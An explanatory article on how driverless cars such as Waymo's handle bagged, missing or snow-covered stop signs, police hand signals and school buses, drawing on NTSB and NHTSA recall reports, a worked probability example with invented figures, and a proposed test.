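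Waymo (2023) says it prepares its cars to respond to hand-held signs at road works, but gives no success rate. Its record with school buses shows that maps and several kinds of sensor don't guarantee a correct stop. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's had recorded nine. Waymo says its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week across the country, but it's impossible to calculate a failure rate without the number of encounters in each city.

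The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the Austin cases, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped on 12 January for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

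Other traffic would also have been a poor guide. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and another followed the Waymo car past it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't show whether the other vehicles influenced the car's software. But a system that treated their behaviour as evidence about the stop arms would have become less likely to keep waiting.

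A driver may also have to stop where there is no stop sign. In California, drivers must treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. A map could show that a junction normally has working lights, but the car would still need the right rule for crossing when they are off.

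## Handling a sign that is bagged, missing or unreadable

A bag over a stop sign usually means that a road crew has suspended the sign and drivers should disregard it. But a prankster can put the same kind of bag over a sign that is still in force, and a crew can forget to remove a bag when the work ends. The camera image may be identical in all three cases, so the car can't decide what to do just by recognising the bag.

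A missing sign is ambiguous in the same way, because a crew, a thief, a storm or a skidding car could have removed it. A sign made unreadable by snow or fading is different, because no authority has decided to suspend it.

### Rules for road crews and drivers

The US manual on road signs and signals, the MUTCD, requires crews to remove or cover a permanent regulatory sign that conflicts with the temporary rules at road works. Temporary regulatory signs must then replace it, according to Roundabout Tech's *Chapter 6G. TTC Zone Regulatory Signs*, an unofficial copy of the MUTCD chapter. A stop sign that has been properly taken out of use should therefore have another form of traffic control nearby, and a bagged sign with no visible road works is suspicious.

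The manual also recommends covering or removing temporary traffic signals that are not in use, according to Roundabout Tech's *part 6l other ttc zone traffic control devices*. The 2003 edition, in ODOT's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, let crews turn a flagger warning sign away from drivers when nobody was directing traffic. A stop sign turned this way would show drivers a bare metal octagon, which a detector that relies on the outline might still report as a stop sign.

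Under FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the public body with jurisdiction over a road, or the owner of a private site road, is responsible for temporary traffic control there. That body should know which signs it has temporarily taken out of use, so it could in principle send car makers a list.

The manual covers how authorities should use signs, but an older edition in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Notice of Proposed Guidance Document* leaves drivers' duties at those signs to state law. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that many states follow, police can't enforce a required sign against a driver if the sign was out of position or not legible enough for an ordinarily observant person to see. Florida and Texas have adopted this rule. It protects the driver from a ticket, but the driver still has to take reasonable care at the junction.

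Germany has a similar principle, under which a sign binds drivers only if they can understand it at a glance, so a snow-covered speed limit sign usually has no effect. The stop sign is a commonly cited exception, because no other German sign is an octagon and drivers can recognise it even when snow covers the lettering. A camera system in Germany should therefore treat a snow-covered octagon as a stop sign. Drivers have much less to recognise when a loose bag hides the outline.

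Ticketing rules can be hard to apply to driverless cars. The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* reports that after a Waymo car drove into a closed market street in Denver in 2026, a police spokesperson said state law provided no way to issue a citation when there was no driver.

### Why a missing sign is dangerous to people too

At many junctions only the side road has stop signs. Drivers on the main road expect side traffic to wait, and they can't tell when a sign facing the side road is missing. A driver on the side road who doesn't know the junction may see no reason to stop.

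In February 1996, three 18-year-olds died near Tampa, Florida, when they drove through a junction where the stop sign was down and a truck hit their car. In 1997, a jury convicted three people of manslaughter, and each received a 15-year prison sentence. They had admitted stealing other signs but denied taking that one. An appeal court overturned the convictions in 2001.

When a stop sign is missing, a map prior (stored data on where stops are required) could help a car where a better camera wouldn't, as long as the software doesn't treat the sign's absence as proof that the stop no longer applies.

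### How much a bag changes the odds

Suppose 98% of mapped stop signs are in force. Of the other 2%, crews have bagged 30% and removed or turned most of the rest. Suppose also that one valid sign in 10,000 has a bag over it at any given time. All these figures are invented. If q is the share of valid signs with a bag, the probability that a bagged sign is in force is

P = 0.98q / (0.98q + 0.02 × 0.3)

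With q = 0.0001, this is 0.000098 / 0.006098, or about 0.016. Seeing the bag lowers the probability from 98% to 1.6%. The result depends heavily on q, which nobody seems to have measured:

| Share of valid signs with a bag (q) | Probability that a bagged sign is in force |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 62% |

If only pranksters bagged signs, q would probably be low. For q to reach 1 in 10,000, they would have to bag one sign in 100 every year, and each bag would have to stay on for about three and a half days. A local craze could still push q much higher in one town for a week.

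Bags that crews forget to remove may matter more. In this example, crews have legitimately bagged 0.6% of all mapped signs at any time. If a typical job lasts 60 days and the bag stays on one day too long, forgotten bags cover 0.6% / 60, or one sign in 10,000. If it stays on ten days too long, they cover one in 1,000, and the chance that a bagged sign is in force rises to about 14%.

Recognition errors have the same effect. If snow covers 10% of valid signs on a winter morning and the software mistakes 1% of those for bagged signs, that also adds one in 1,000 to q. The software could reduce such errors by checking nearby signs, since snow usually covers several signs on a street.

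The rule about replacement signs gives the car a better check, which is to look for temporary signs, signals or a flagger. Suppose the car sees such temporary control at 95% of the places where a crew has bagged a stop sign, but at only 1% of the places where someone has bagged a valid one. If q is 1 in 10,000, the probability that the stop sign is in force starts at 1.6%. It falls to about 0.02% if the car sees temporary control and rises to about 24% if it doesn't.

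The same method works for a sign that has disappeared. If crews have taken down 60% of the signs that are not in force, and one valid sign in 10,000 is missing because of theft or damage, there is a 0.8% chance that drivers should still stop where a sign is missing. If one valid sign in 1,000 is missing, the chance is 7.5%. After a hurricane that knocks down 5% of valid signs, it is 80%, so software that assumes the same rate of missing signs in all weather would make its worst mistakes after a storm.

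### Weighing a needless stop against a missed one

If a bagged sign has a 1.6% chance of being in force, the car should stop, because that is just over the earlier 1% limit. That limit assumed that running a valid sign is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car would be right to drive on only if running a valid sign were less than about 61 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

It can also slow down, look both ways and give way without stopping completely. Suppose this costs a fifth as much as a needless stop if the sign is out of force, and ten times as much as a needless stop if the sign is valid. The table gives the average cost of each choice, measured in needless stops:

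| Chance that the sign is in force | Drive on | Slow and give way | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 14% | 14 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 62% | 62 | 6.3 | 0.38 |

With these costs, driving on is best below about 0.2%, slowing from there up to about 7%, and stopping above that. A bagged sign falls in the lowest range if temporary control is visible and in the highest if it isn't.

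The risks of stopping needlessly and of missing a stop depend on the junction. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road with a lorry close behind. Missing a stop is more dangerous where buildings hide the crossing traffic, and less dangerous at an all-way stop, where the other drivers also expect to stop.

### What the car can do at the junction

The simplest policy is to stop wherever the map shows a stop sign. The car then stops even if a prankster has covered the sign or a thief has taken it, but it also stops at every sign that has been officially taken out of service until the map is updated. Drivers behind can see the bag and may not expect the car to stop.

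Slowing and giving way works only if the car's sensors can detect traffic far enough along the other road. At 10 mph, the car needs about 3.4 seconds to travel 15 metres and clear a two-lane road. A vehicle on the other road at 35 mph covers about 52 metres in that time. If a hedge or parked lorry hides part of those 52 metres, the car has to stop or creep forward until it has a clear view.

Temporary traffic control should take priority over both the map and the bagged sign, but the car has to recognise it and give it that priority. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (June 2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

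Temporary control can also be incomplete or contradictory. In Denver, people had moved the barricades aside so that vendors could unload, and the car drove slowly through the market, stopping when people were near. Futurism's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Flummoxed by Construction Worker's Hand Signals* describes a video in which a worker waved at a Waymo car while pointing a stop sign at it. The car halted and didn't turn left. Waiting is a defensible response to a stop sign, and the cause of the car's behaviour is unclear, but the article treats it as a failure and assumes that a human driver would have followed the worker's arm.

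The car also has to decide whose directions to follow. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A uniform is some evidence of authority, but road workers don't dress like police, and a prankster who bags a sign can easily buy a reflective vest too.

A driverless car can request help from remote staff, but it usually has to start braking first and make the request while it slows or waits. If it detects the bag from 60 metres away at 35 mph, it has about 1.5 seconds before its normal braking point at 36 metres.

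Remote staff can do useful things that the car can't. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But an agent who has only the car's camera images sees the same ambiguous bag as the car does. To find out whether the sign is suspended, the agent would need the road authority's list of suspended signs or someone there to call. Remote staff can also be wrong, as when an assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

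### The officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's recall of November 2026 involved a car that stopped correctly for temporary control and then moved off too soon. Press accounts of the company's filing with NHTSA describe a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The fullest of these, TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, gives this sequence:

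1. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line.
2. Crossing traffic temporarily hid the officer from the car.
3. The intersection appeared clear, and the car drove into it.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

TecnoAndroid concludes that the system didn't remember the officer's gesture, and AutoSpies writes that the car apparently "forgot" the instruction. These are interpretations, and the same sequence could occur if the software had stored the instruction but treated it as expired or gave more weight to the apparently empty intersection.

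Whichever it was, losing sight of the officer shouldn't have counted as permission to go. As with a sign behind a lorry, a blocked view is not evidence that the officer has left.

A car could store an officer's command much as sign memory stores a sign, but it would need a different rule for deleting the command. A command to stop should last until an officer cancels it or the car has a clear view and can tell that nobody is directing traffic any more. A car that waited indefinitely could block the junction, so after a set time it should ask for help while staying stopped.

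Even with no officer present, the car should also have entered the junction slowly enough to stop for a vehicle emerging from behind the obstruction. Keeping the command in memory would probably have prevented this crash, but not a similar one at a junction where the stop sign was missing.

Waymo filed this recall and another about closed freeway lanes on 19 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. Waymo began sending out the update for hand signals in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. No public test result shows how well the updated cars follow an officer they can no longer see.

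In a statement to Engadget, Waymo called the recalls voluntary and a standard part of its safety approach (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The company had stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

The earlier school-bus recall also concerned cars that moved off too soon. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A tester therefore has to check what makes a stopped car start moving again.

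### A test for bagged and missing signs

News outlets don't seem to have reported any test of a self-driving car at a bagged or removed stop sign, though a manufacturer or research team may have run one without publicity. The incidents with officers, flaggers and barricades are the closest evidence, but none of them shows what a car does when a stop sign marked on its map is covered by a bag.

A tester could find out at a closed junction that is already on the car's map, using a dummy vehicle as crossing traffic. With the invented probabilities and costs used above, the right responses would be:

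| What the car finds | Temporary control | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag over the sign | Signs or a flagger giving the car priority | Drive on as directed |
| Bag over the sign | None | Stop |
| Sign and post gone | None | Slow and give way, or stop if the view is blocked |
| Sign and post gone after a storm | None | Stop |
| Snow over the face, octagon visible | None | Stop |

The tester should repeat each case at a junction that isn't on the map. If the car stops at a bag only when the map contains the sign, it is using the map. If it stops at both junctions, it may be reacting to the bag or to the layout of the junction. Testing it with the bag on an ordinary post away from any junction would help tell which. A car that drives past the bag at normal speed in every case has probably learned to ignore bagged signs, so a prankster could make it miss a valid stop sign by covering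 the sign with a bin liner.
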